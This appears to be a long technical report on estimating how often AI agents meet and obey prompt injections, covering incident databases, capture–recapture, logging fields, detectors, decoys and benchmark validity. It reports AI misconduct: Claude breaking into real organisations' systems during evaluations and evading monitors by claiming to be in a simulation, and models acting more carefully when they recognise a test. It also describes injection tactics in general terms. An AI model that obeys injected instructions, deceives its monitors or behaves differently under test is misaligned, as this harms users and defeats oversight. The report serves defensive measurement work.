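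General databases rely mostly on the news. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers help to build, held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news articles, held 9,218. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) recounts a conversation with a regular contributor, who would stop looking for reports on an incident when new articles added nothing interesting or time ran out. The paper argues that such data typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur.

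The news also covers some incidents more than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Mengesha and colleagues expect that a chatbot's shocking answer in the United States will be recorded, but that a credit-scoring model that slowly disadvantages people in a non-English-speaking country probably won't be. By the same reasoning, an agent that publicly insults a customer is much more likely to be recorded than one that forwards an invoice to a thief.

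Databases also differ in what they count as one incident. The OECD's system groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so a story that stays in the news longer can become several incidents. In the AI Incident Database, one entry may cover thousands of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for conversations in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 entries, which together represented 10,014 to 110,025 cases.

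Trends in incident reports are just as hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects on the AI Incident Database. Growing interest in AI leads to more reports, but as AI becomes routine, each incident attracts less coverage. The paper suggests that the resulting under-reporting is by far the larger effect. Reports can also arrive months after the event, so the most recent months tend to look safer than they were. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes to correct for this by estimating the usual delay and adding the reports probably still to come, as epidemiologists do during an outbreak. It also divides the counts by a measure of how much people use the systems, to account for growth. Neither correction can recover incidents that are never reported.

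### Estimating how many failures nobody recorded

Comparing two incomplete lists of cases can help estimate how many are missing from both. This method is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and then check how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose a company's employees report 20 occasions in a year on which an agent carried out an injected instruction. The company's monitoring finds 30, and six are on both lists, so the company knows of 44 failures. Monitoring found six of the 20 that employees reported, or 30%. If it found 30% of all failures, its 30 cases imply a total of 100. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. Chapman's estimator adjusts it for small numbers:

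(20 + 1) × (30 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 = 92

By this estimate, there were 92 failures in total. The company recorded 44 of them, or 48%, and the other 48 were on neither list. This recording rate is the last factor in the chain from hostile text to a recorded failure. The estimate is rough because it depends on only six matches between the lists. A standard 95% interval for the total runs from 46 to 138.

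Matching the lists is difficult. An employee may write that the assistant "did something weird with my calendar", while the monitoring system records the same attack as a blocked connection an hour later. The table shows how much a few matching errors matter.

| What happened with the six matches | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| All six are correct | 92 |
| Two of them are really different failures | 129 |
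| The company overlooked two further matches | 71 |
| Three exist only because a complaint led the monitoring team to look | 146 |

In the last row, monitoring found only 27 failures by itself, and employees had also reported three of them. Counting the other three as independent finds makes monitoring look more complete than it is, so the estimated total comes out too low.

The same bias arises when both sources are better at detecting the same kind of failure. Suppose there were 200 failures, 50 conspicuous and 150 quiet. Employees report 30% of the conspicuous ones and one in 30 of the quiet ones, while monitoring finds 40% and one in 15. The expected lists then contain 20 and 30 failures, with about six on both. These numbers match the example, but the true total is more than twice the estimate. Another 500 silent thefts that neither source could detect would not change the lists.

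Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested how shared blind spots in agent logs affect estimates of the number of actions taken. He replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system and interrupted two of its logs at the same time, while a separate ledger kept the true count. Each run had 316 to 353 actions. Chapman's estimator, applied to the two logs, was 54 actions too low on average, and its 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. When he pooled the two logs and compared them with a record of what the agent had changed by the end, the interval contained the true count in 250 runs, because that record didn't fail when the logs did.

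An analyst can't detect the problem from the estimate itself. In another of Theodoro's tests, with simulated losses and three logs, actions that one log couldn't record were a fifth more likely to be missing from the others. This reduced the share of correct intervals to 19% but barely widened the intervals.

Dependence can also push the estimate up. If monitoring catches a failure and reverses it before the employee sees it, that failure is unlikely to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. Either bias is plausible with employee reports and automated monitoring, so a company should find out how each case reached each list before it trusts the total.

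The method is least useful for public databases. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same news stories, so a large overlap between them would mainly reflect their similar sources. Kumar and colleagues likewise say that the 115 duplicates they merged can't show how many events nobody disclosed.

Unequal reporting can distort comparisons as well as totals. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examined cases of the nerve disease ALS among US military personnel around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded rate was 0.57 per 100,000 a year among deployed personnel and 0.38 among the rest, a ratio of 1.5. Adding the estimated missing cases raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44, and the ratio to 1.7. Similarly, one agent might attract fewer complaints than another only because its users check its work less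 often.

### Signals without rates

Drug regulators have long experience with this kind of evidence. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send them reports of suspected side effects, but most side effects go unreported. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug. Regulators therefore use them to find possible problems that deserve investigation, not to calculate how common a side effect is.

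Analysts can look for a signal by comparing reports with other reports. If liver failure accounts for 3% of the reports about one drug and 1% of the reports about all other drugs, the proportional reporting ratio is 3. Calculating the ratio doesn't require a count of patients, and if people under-report all of a drug's side effects equally, the under-reporting cancels out. Publicity can distort the ratio, because a news story about liver failure prompts people to report it more often. Similarly, *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites evidence that voluntary reports in aviation increase after accidents.

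Operators could compare complaints about different agents to find problems worth testing. If leaked passwords made up 12% of the complaints about one coding agent and 3% of those about others, that would be a good reason to replay password-stealing attacks on that agent, but it wouldn't show how often the agent leaks passwords in use. NASA similarly warns, as Kumar and colleagues note, that its voluntary reports from pilots and other aviation staff can't be used to estimate how often incidents occur or whether they are becoming more common.

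Medical researchers turn a signal into a rate by following a known number of patients, including those who stay well. The equivalent for an agent is a log of every encounter, including those where nothing went wrong.

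## How to design logs that make rare attacks countable

Nobody knows in advance which of 10 million pages contain an injection, so to log every encounter, an operator must first log everything the agents read. Most entries can be short. The table lists what an operator should record and how each field helps connect items read to recorded failures.

| Field | What to record | What it helps estimate |
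|---|---|---|
| Items read | The type of source, such as web page, email or bug report, and the text as the model received it | Items read; encounter rate for each source |
| Origin and author | The web address or sender, and the account that wrote the text | Encounter rate; number of unrelated attacks |
| Versions | The model and every safeguard in use | Susceptibility and safeguards, before and after an update |
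| Permissions | The tools and data the agent could use | Susceptibility |
| Tool calls | Every call, including failed and blocked ones | Susceptibility; share that safeguards let through |
| Outcome code | What the agent did with the injection | Susceptibility; share that safeguards let through |
| Route of discovery | Whether a detector, a user or a random check found the injection | Share recorded |

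A log needs the text the agent read, not just the web address, because pages change and some sites may show an injection only to agents. It also needs the text's format, since Khodayari and colleagues found models more likely to follow an injection in plain text than in HTML. The log should include the agent's permissions because an agent without access to email can't forward a password by email, and an analyst who doesn't know about the restriction may think the agent resisted the attack.

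Six outcome codes cover most encounters. The counts below are for an invented period with 80 encounters.

| Outcome code | What the agent did | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Did the user's task without mentioning the injection | 58 |
| Flagged | Did the user's task and warned about the injection | 12 |
| Refused | Stopped working on the task | 6 |
| Partly obeyed | Took some of the steps the attacker wanted | 1 |
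| Obeyed | Took all of them | 1 |
| Blocked | Tried to obey, but a safeguard stopped the action | 2 |

The agent tried to obey in 4 of the 80 encounters, so its estimated susceptibility is 5%, with a 95% upper bound of 11%. A log of completed failures would have contained one or two entries and would not have shown how many attacks the agent resisted. The codes provide much weaker evidence about the safeguards, which let through two of the four attempts. That result is compatible with a true share anywhere from 7% to 93%, so tests with the safeguards on and off are still better evidence of how often the safeguards fail.

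An agent can warn about an injection and obey it anyway, so the code "obeyed" should take precedence over "flagged". Reviewers also need a code for cases they can't resolve, or they will probably file them under "ignored". If a filter removes an injection before the model reads it, the model has no response to code, so the operator has to replay the text to learn whether the attack was dangerous or harmless.

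### The false-alarm problem

Before anyone can assign an outcome code, a detector has to pick out the items that may contain injections. With one attack per 3.3 million GitHub items, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items raises about 3,300 false alarms for each attack. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each alarm would need more than 27 hours to find one attack. The ratio is better for web pages, but the same detector would still raise about 10,000 false alarms per 10 million pages and catch at most 80 attacks.

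The usual remedy is a second, more careful detector that checks the first one's alarms. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms, the reviewer on GitHub would have 33 to read per attack instead of 3,300. In practice it will dismiss fewer, because the items that the first detector wrongly flagged are harder than average to classify. In Nakibly and Babo's search, the stronger model kept 38% of what the fast model had passed on, and nearly all of that was harmless. Each detector also misses some real attacks. If two detectors each catch 90% of the attacks they check and their mistakes are independent, only 81% of attacks will get past both checks to the reviewer.

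Old logs can reveal incidents that nobody reported. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs that found three cases of Claude breaking into real organisations' systems, although none involved prompt injection. The review missed a fourth case because it overlooked a set of relevant transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found all four known cases again and no others as serious. Known cases are a good check on a detector, but four are very few, since a search that finds only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time.

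### Estimating what the detector missed

Suppose a detector scans the fleet's 10 million pages and reviewers confirm 60 of its alarms as injections. The number of encounters is 60 plus however many the detector missed. The operator can estimate the misses by reading pages that raised no alarm or by planting test injections.

If reviewers read 20,000 random unflagged pages and find no injections, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of missed injections at 3/20,000, or 0.015%. In 10 million pages, that allows about 1,500 misses, so the fleet could have had from 60 to 1,560 encounters. To lower the bound to 20 misses, reviewers would have to read 1.5 million such pages and find no injections. Reviewers also overlook some injections, and if they notice only 90% of those they read, the bound of 1,500 rises to almost 1,700.

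Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by concentrating on pages that the detector found somewhat suspicious. Statisticians call this kind of design, in which a cheap test covers everything and an expensive one covers a chosen sample, two-phase sampling. Each injection in the sample stands for several in the whole group:

estimated misses in a group = injections found × pages in the group / pages reviewed

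Suppose 100,000 unflagged pages scored just below the detector's threshold. Reviewers read 10,000 of them and find two injections, which gives an estimate of 20 misses in that group. They use the other half of their effort to read 10,000 of the remaining 9.9 million pages and find none. The estimate for the borderline group is now useful, but the upper bound on misses in the rest has risen to almost 3,000. This matters because an injection of a kind that the detector doesn't recognise at all will score low and end up in the larger group.

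Planting injections is far more efficient. The operator adds 200 harmless test injections to copies of ordinary pages, mixes the copies into what the detector scans, and counts how many the detector flags. If it flags 150, its recall is 75%, and 60 confirmed real injections imply a total of 60/0.75 = 80. Allowing for chance in both the test and the real count, the 95% range is roughly 68 to 92. This is a form of capture–recapture in which the operator marks the texts in advance and so knows how many marked texts are in circulation.

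The narrow range depends on the assumption that the detector is as good at finding real injections as planted ones. The next table shows how the estimate changes if it isn't.

| Recall on real injections | Estimated encounters | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80 | 20 |
| 50% | 120 | 60 |
| 25% | 240 | 180 |
| 5% | 1,200 | 1,140 |

The clean sample of 20,000 pages rules out only a recall below about 4%, so all of these rows remain possible. The operator therefore has to judge from other evidence whether the planted texts resemble the real ones.

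### Why planted injections may be too easy

A team that writes test injections will probably start from published examples, which the detector's developers have also used. Its test texts will then contain obvious commands to ignore earlier instructions. Real attackers have reasons to write differently, and some try several versions to get past filters, such as the author of the fake advertisement for military glasses, who tried 24 versions.

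General-purpose detectors did poorly on résumés. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the length of résumés, because a short hidden passage is hard to detect in a long ordinary text. Most of the hidden passages also contained no instruction. A team that tested a detector by planting explicit commands in short pages would therefore overestimate how well it works on real résumés, at least if the operator also wants to count hidden keywords.

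Planted texts can also be harder to detect than real injections. Most known injections on the web come from a few dozen templates, so a detector that recognizes those templates will catch most of the injections that agents encounter. If the team plants 200 original texts, it will underestimate the detector's recall and therefore overestimate the number of encounters.

The best test set is probably a collection of attacks that others captured in the wild, in the proportions in which agents meet them, and which the detector's developers haven't seen. Testers should hide them in the same places as real attackers do, such as HTML comments and tiny print. The operator can check the result against real injections that came to light in some other way, for example through a customer or another company. If the detector caught 75% of the planted texts but had flagged only 4 of 12 injections that others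 reported, the planted ones were too easy. (Reported attacks are themselves an unusual selection, so this is a rough check.)

Planted texts are less suited to measuring susceptibility. A harmless test injection has to ask for something trivial, such as adding a certain word to a summary, and a model that complies might still refuse to send a password to a stranger. But similar drills can measure the share of failures that gets recorded, which is otherwise the hardest quantity to estimate. The operator scripts an agent to behave as if an attacker had hijacked it, for example by sending a fake customer list to an address the operator controls. If monitoring and users together report 12 of 50 such drills, the estimated share is 24%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 38%. Real attackers may be stealthier than the script, so the share of real failures that gets recorded could be lower.

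### Decoys

Operators can also add decoy tools, which have no legitimate use and which only a hijacked agent should call. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes such tools and treats any call to one as a confirmed injection with 100% precision, on the grounds that no ordinary request leads to it. This is a little too confident, because agents sometimes call the wrong tool when nobody is attacking them. The same detector also raises an alarm when a text merely mentions a decoy's name, so a discussion of the detector could easily set it off. Even so, a call to a decoy tool is much stronger evidence of an injection than a suspicious phrase.

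Fake passwords and access tokens work the same way. Security teams have planted such secrets, called honeytokens, in ordinary computer systems for over 20 years. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) studies how to set the alarm threshold when an agent holds them.

These traps miss any attack that doesn't touch them. Fewer than half of the GitHub attacks tried to steal secrets, so a fake token would have missed the rest. Attackers who name the agent's real tools, as some did, also have no reason to use a decoy. The traps also trigger only when the agent obeys an attack, so they help count failures but not the attacks the agent resisted.

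A more ambitious version is a decoy agent, which has no real user or data and reads the same kind of material as working agents. Microsoft researchers tried this with web browsers two decades ago. *Automated Web Patrol with Strider HoneyMonkeys* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2006) describes programs that opened websites in browsers on virtual machines to find sites that attacked them. CRN's *Microsoft's HoneyMonkeys Show Patching Windows Works* reports that the team used 12 to 25 machines, some with no security updates, some with a few and some with all of them. Sites using old flaws could infect only the outdated machines, so a site that infected a fully updated machine had to be using a flaw that nobody had fixed.

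With agents, models of different strength could serve the same purpose as the different updates. A weak model, used as a decoy, would reveal many injections by obeying them, and the operator could then give the same pages to the strong model that customers use. The decoy wouldn't find every injection, because small models followed only 8% of the web injections in plain text. At that rate, a decoy that met 80 injections would obey about six. But the decoy handles no one's private data, so the operator can store everything it reads and search the text for the injections it didn't obey.

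Decoys give a poor estimate of the encounter rate for agents that attackers single out. A decoy project that nobody has heard of would be attacked far less often than gemini-cli. Similarly, a decoy mailbox doesn't get the mail that a finance director gets.

Decoys may also have to run for a long time before they record a relevant attack. *Hunting for AI Hackers* reports on a decoy server meant to attract AI agents that attack computers, which is the reverse of a decoy agent. The server recorded 7,584,034 interactions in three months, of which seven possibly came from AI agents and only one met both of the researchers' tests.

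Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), an AI attacker named Rouxii correctly identified open-source decoy servers 97% of the time when its prompt listed the telltale signs, compared with 19% without the list. A website that shows injections only to agents could similarly hide them from visitors that look like decoys. Decoy agents should therefore use the same software and settings as real ones, and preferably similar network addresses.

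### Detectors that share the agent's blind spots

Many detectors are language models, so an injection that fools the agent may fool the detector for the same reason. The injection might be presented as part of an authorised test, or it might be written well enough that neither model detects anything odd. Anthropic found a related weakness when it tried new monitors on the break-ins from its evaluations. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning would have missed the most worrying case because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

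If the detector tends to miss the same injections that the agent obeys, the estimate of susceptibility is distorted much more than the count of encounters. Suppose 70 of the 80 encounters are crude and 10 are well made. The agent obeys half of the well-made injections and none of the crude ones, and the detector finds 90% of the crude injections and 20% of the well-made ones.

| | All encounters | Encounters the detector finds |
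|---|---|---|
| Crude | 70 | 63 |
| Well made | 10 | 2 |
| Obeyed | 5 | 1 |
| Susceptibility | 6.3% | 1.5% |

An operator who plants crude test injections will measure the detector's recall at 90% and estimate a total of 72 encounters, which is close to the true number. But the agent will look four times as resistant in the log as it is.

The two detectors in *Confidently Wrong* didn't have this problem, so it isn't inevitable. Once a random check or another source has found some injections that a detector missed, operators can check the detector for this problem by replaying those injections alongside the ones it caught. They can also add detectors that work differently, such as a simple program that looks for text a human reader couldn't see. Such a program has no language model for an attacker to fool, but it misses attacks in visible text.

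Monitoring the agent's actions as well as the text it reads catches some failures that a text detector misses, but it can bias the log in the other direction. Suppose a text detector finds 20 of 80 encounters, including one in which the agent obeyed the injection, and a monitor of tool calls finds all five in which it obeyed. The combined log has 24 encounters and five failures, for an apparent susceptibility of 21%. This is too high because either method can find an obeyed injection, but only the text detector can find a resisted one. The log therefore needs to record how each encounter was found. An analyst who knows that the text detector's recall is 25% can then estimate 80 encounters from its 20 finds and divide the five failures by 80, which gives the correct 6.3%.

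### Sampling, privacy and retention

Keeping the full transcript of every task is expensive, and the transcripts contain other people's emails and documents. Keeping only a random sample reduces both problems but works badly for rare events. If the operator keeps 1% of transcripts and the 80 encounters occur in different tasks, there is a 45% chance that the sample contains none of them.

Logging systems should therefore choose what to keep after the agent has read the text and a detector has scanned it. Some decide earlier. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for the records software produces about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields that may matter when software decides whether to keep the record of a model call and that should be available when the call starts. These include the type of operation, the provider and the model,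 but none of them indicates whether the call contains an injection. The conventions also allow a separate process to store the text elsewhere regardless of that decision, which is the better option for counting attacks.

An operator could keep all the short entries, the full transcript of every task with an alarm, and a small random sample of the other transcripts. The log should record each stored transcript's probability of selection, because an injection found in a 1% sample counts as 100 in the estimate, while one found in a group kept in full counts as one.

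A public web page is much less sensitive than an email, although the fact that a particular person's agent read it may be private. An operator could therefore keep the text of public pages, separate from any user's name, and delete private messages after a short time. Before deleting the messages, the operator can scan them with automated detectors and replay suspicious ones in a sealed test. Afterwards, the operator only has to keep the outcome code and a few details about the attack. A fingerprint that is always the same for identical texts can be used to recognise exact copies later, but it won't match reworded copies and can't be used to replay the attack.

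If logs are kept only briefly, they may be deleted before anyone knows to check them, because outsiders often discover attacks long after they happened. Microsoft keeps audit logs of other companies' AI applications for 180 days. Nakibly and Babo's list includes 11 attacks from before June 2026. If a targeted project had a 180-day limit and checked its logs at the end of November, it would have found no record of how its agents handled those attacks. Longer retention also lets an operator run better detectors on old text as they become available.

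### What standards record and what developers disclose

By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out a model's instructions, inputs and outputs because they are often large and sensitive. Operators can choose to save this text, either in the ordinary record or separately with its own access controls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's name, version and data source. Microsoft's audit log for its Copilot products records some of the other data that an estimate needs.

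| What an estimate needs | OpenTelemetry's fields for model, agent and tool calls | Common properties in Microsoft's audit log |
|---|---|---|
| Items read | Full text, if the operator opts in | Identifier, type and location of each file, email or other resource |
| Author of the text | No field | No field, but the identifier may lead to the author |
| Model and agent version | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls | Name of the tool; arguments and results if the operator opts in | Plugins in use, and actions on resources |
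| Injection detected | No field | Yes-or-no flag for each resource |
| Outcome | No field | No field |

Microsoft's flag for each resource is unusually helpful because it links an alarm to the text that caused it. But an operator can't use the number of flags as a count of encounters without knowing the detector's recall and false-alarm rate. Microsoft's June 2026 guide to investigating incidents that involve its AI products treats a similar flag, for users who try to override the model's rules, as a possible sign of an attack and not as confirmation, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*. The audit log omits the full text of prompts and responses, so investigators must retrieve it from another system before assigning an outcome code.

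Logging tools are starting to record safeguards' decisions separately. Microsoft offers an OpenTelemetry package that attaches each safeguard's decision to the model or tool call it protects, and allows several records when safeguards run in sequence. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* lists what each finding can contain, including the type of risk, its severity and the version of the policy that triggered it. With these records, an analyst could separate results from before and after a change to the safeguards, and see which safeguard stopped an action.

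The missing outcome field is the largest gap in both systems. OpenTelemetry's conventions provide names for evaluation results, so an operator could probably use them to store outcome codes, but two operators might define "obeyed" differently. A shared definition would let them pool their counts, which matters when each has few encounters. The conventions may still add one, as they were still in development in August 2026 according to TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure company.

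Developers of widely used agents can count attacks much better than any single operator, but they publish little about it. In a November 2025 post, OpenAI described several AI-based monitors that identify and block injections and help it catch people who use its platform to develop them. The company can update these monitors quickly when it discovers a new attack. The post doesn't disclose the number of items scanned, injections found, false alarms or missed attacks. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI saw little use of prompt injection because attacks were rare or because its monitors missed them.

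Operators who buy an agent as a service often have only part of the record. They can see what happened in their own systems, but may not know which injections the developer's filters removed or when the developer changed those filters. The developer knows this, but may not know whether an email the agent sent was legitimate.

A developer could publish useful figures without revealing anyone's data. For each type of source and each model version, outsiders would need the number of items read, the number of confirmed injections, the detector's recall on planted tests and the count for each outcome code. Attackers could use these figures to find where detection is weakest, for example if a table showed 30% recall for calendar invitations and 90% for web pages. Publishing the figures a few months late, after the developer has fixed the worst gaps, would remove most of that advantage.

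Some questions, such as whether reviewers assigned the outcome codes correctly, require access to the transcripts. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of the break-ins. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and allows employees to share confidential information. A similar arrangement for prompt injection could let outside reviewers check a random sample of a developer's unflagged items and plant test injections that the developer hasn't seen.

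## How benchmark scores relate to failure rates in use

*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, still ranks prompt injection as the most dangerous threat to language models. Attacks can succeed often in tests even though few incidents are known, because testers collect strong attacks and make sure the agent reads them. Estimating the failure rate in use from a benchmark score is harder than explaining this difference.

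### What a fair comparison needs

An attack success rate is comparable to susceptibility or, if the test ran with safeguards on, to the share of encounters that end in a failure. It is not comparable to a failure rate per page, which also depends on how often the agent meets injections. An agent that obeys 12% of the injections it reads and meets eight per million pages fails about once per million pages.

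Both numbers must then refer to the same model version and settings, safeguards, kind of task, unit and definition of success. A mismatch in any of these can change the result considerably. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, a language model judged that 19.6% of attacks had succeeded, while fixed rules applied to the same runs gave 15.4%.

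Trials are easy to miscount when attackers adapt. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. The success rate of such a campaign is comparable with that of determined attackers in real use, but not with that of single injections that an agent happens to read.

No developer or researcher seems to have published a pair of numbers for prompt injection that meets these conditions. Some developers don't even publish the test result. According to VentureBeat, Google described improvements in Gemini 3's resistance but gave no absolute success rates.

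Anthropic's post comes closest to comparing benchmark scores with failure rates in use. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those in which users approved actions themselves. The 0% and the 2.4% measure different things, because an agent can do such harm without an attacker and flagged sessions are not a random sample.

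Another partial comparison of test and real failure rates involves the filter that auto mode uses to block dangerous actions. The website gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's figures from March 2026, when the filter missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had been overeager and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The miss rate was about three times as high on the real actions, but the two sets contained different kinds of action. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for those actions could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In a later test, the filter missed 7% of synthetic attacks, and Anthropic warns against treating that figure as the miss rate on real traffic.

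### Adjusting for the mix of attacks

Even when everything else matches, a benchmark usually contains a different mix of attacks from the one that agents meet. If the success rate for each type of attack is known, an analyst can correct for this:

field susceptibility = Σ (share of attack type in use × success rate for that type)

Suppose simple attacks succeed against an agent 1% of the time and tailored ones 15% of the time. If 5% of the attacks in use are tailored and the rest are simple, the overall success rate is 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.7%.

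| Mix of attacks | Share tailored | Average success rate | Failures expected in 80 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 80% | 12.2% | 9.8 |
| Use, often targeted | 50% | 8.0% | 6.4 |
| Use, seldom targeted | 5% | 1.7% | 1.4 |

The agent is equally resistant in all three rows, but its benchmark score is seven times its susceptibility in the last one.

The shares depend on how "tailored" is defined. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, and 24 addressed a particular kind of agent. With the invented success rates above, susceptibility is 3.9% if only the nine count as tailored and 8.8% if the 24 do. The same definition must be used for the field and the benchmark, and the shares must be of encounters, not of distinct texts.

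Many benchmarks publish only an average score, which is not enough to estimate an agent's failure rate in use. An agent that fails against 12.2% of attacks on a benchmark with 80% tailored attacks might resist every simple attack and fail against 15.25% of the tailored ones. It would then fail against about 0.8% of attacks in a mix where 5% are tailored. If simple and tailored attacks worked equally well, it would fail against 12.2% of that mix. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found a similar problem with detectors, whose average scores hid severe failures on particular types of text, and recommends testing each type separately.

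A benchmark with few simple attacks also gives an imprecise estimate of the failure rate in use when many real attacks are simple. If only 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 attacks are simple and two of those succeed, the result is compatible with a true success rate for simple attacks of 0.1% to 3.6%. The overall rate, estimated at 1.7%, could therefore be anywhere from 0.9% to 4.1%, even if the rate for tailored attacks is exactly right. Related attacks widen the range further. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may contain the same one many times.

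The formula assumes that each type of attack works as often in use as in the test. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking test and use, even a perfect test score places no upper bound on the failure rate in use. Attacks that work could be almost absent from the test but make up nearly all the attacks the agent encounters in use.

### Why the same attack can work more or less often in use

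Real attacks tend to succeed less often than test attacks because most are crude and reused. But real deployments can be more vulnerable than the tested system. Many run small models, which did worst in both replays, and users may remove safeguards. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

Asking the user for approval may stop fewer attacks in real use than benchmark scores suggest. Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see. In a controlled study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more other requests. If a benchmark counts every attack that triggers a request for approval as blocked, its score will greatly overstate how well users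 like these are protected.

Persistent attackers can try repeatedly and target a particular safeguard. Trajectory Labs' attacks had been developed against an older model. Within three weeks of Anthropic's post, Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) relayed a researcher's claim that an attack made for auto mode worked 80% of the time.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a detector based on GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model is more careful when it notices signs of a test, its score will make it look safer than it is in real use. None of these tests was for prompt injection, so the size of any such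 effect on injection benchmarks is unknown.

#### Prompts from real applications

*Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the agent's task matters. It combined 37 tasks with 185 injected requests and 21 ways of wording an attack, for 143,745 queries per full run. Thirty of the tasks use system prompts from custom versions of ChatGPT that people had built. The other seven are standard laboratory tasks, such as detecting spam, although the abstract describes all 37 as real-world applications.

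| Model | Attacks that succeeded, real applications' prompts | Attacks that succeeded, laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 32.0% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.3% | 6.6% |

Cui and colleagues attribute the gap to how open-ended the tasks are. The most vulnerable application was a virtual girlfriend, for which 63% of attacks on Llama3 succeeded. Its prompt doesn't limit what the user may ask for, so an injected request to analyse electric car sales looks like another request from the user. The spam detector may answer only "spam" or "not spam", and only 6% of attacks on it succeeded. Attacks also had a low success rate on a real application that converts one programming format into another, so the rate may depend on how open-ended the task is rather than on whether the application is real or made for the laboratory.

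Laboratory tasks also made some defences look better than they were. Marking the untrusted text with special characters cut the attack success rate against Llama3 from 14.9% to 4.2% on laboratory tasks, a reduction of 72%. With the real applications' prompts, the rate fell from 33.4% to 23.6%, a reduction of 29%.

These results are weaker evidence about agents, because Cui and colleagues tested models without tools and counted an attack as successful if the answer addressed the injected request and didn't refuse it. Many of the requests were harmless, and these succeeded against Llama3 48% of the time, compared with 13% for requests that broke usage policies. Despite the large number of queries, the laboratory average comes from only seven tasks. But the gap appeared in all four models tested and is large enough that an operator should ask whether a benchmark's tasks are as open-ended as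 the agent's own.

Simple wordings worked better than complex ones in these tests, with success rates of 39.7% and 24.6% on Llama3. Many of the complex wordings came from known jailbreaks (prompts that try to make a model break its rules), which developers had probably trained the models to resist. Someone who assumes that sophisticated attacks always succeed more often could therefore reweight a benchmark in the wrong direction.

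### Can benchmarks at least rank models?

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. A comparison is sound if the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and the test measures those quantities accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of the first problem is a study in which one jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another on 31%. The first method generated 392 responses to each request and used the most promising one, while the second generated only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. They then took 160 requests with no jailbreak and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2, with its output set to be highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one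 response counted as harmful. That is close to the 88% reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks in another study, although the two studies used different judges.

Their second problem includes judges that make more mistakes on one model than on another. If a judge detects a share TPR of real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures, then

expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

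In one example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and a judge correctly classifies about 80% of the responses from each. The measured success rate is nevertheless 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them. False alarms distort the measured rate most for resistant agents. If attacks succeed 0.5% of the time, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures will produce a measured rate of about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate.

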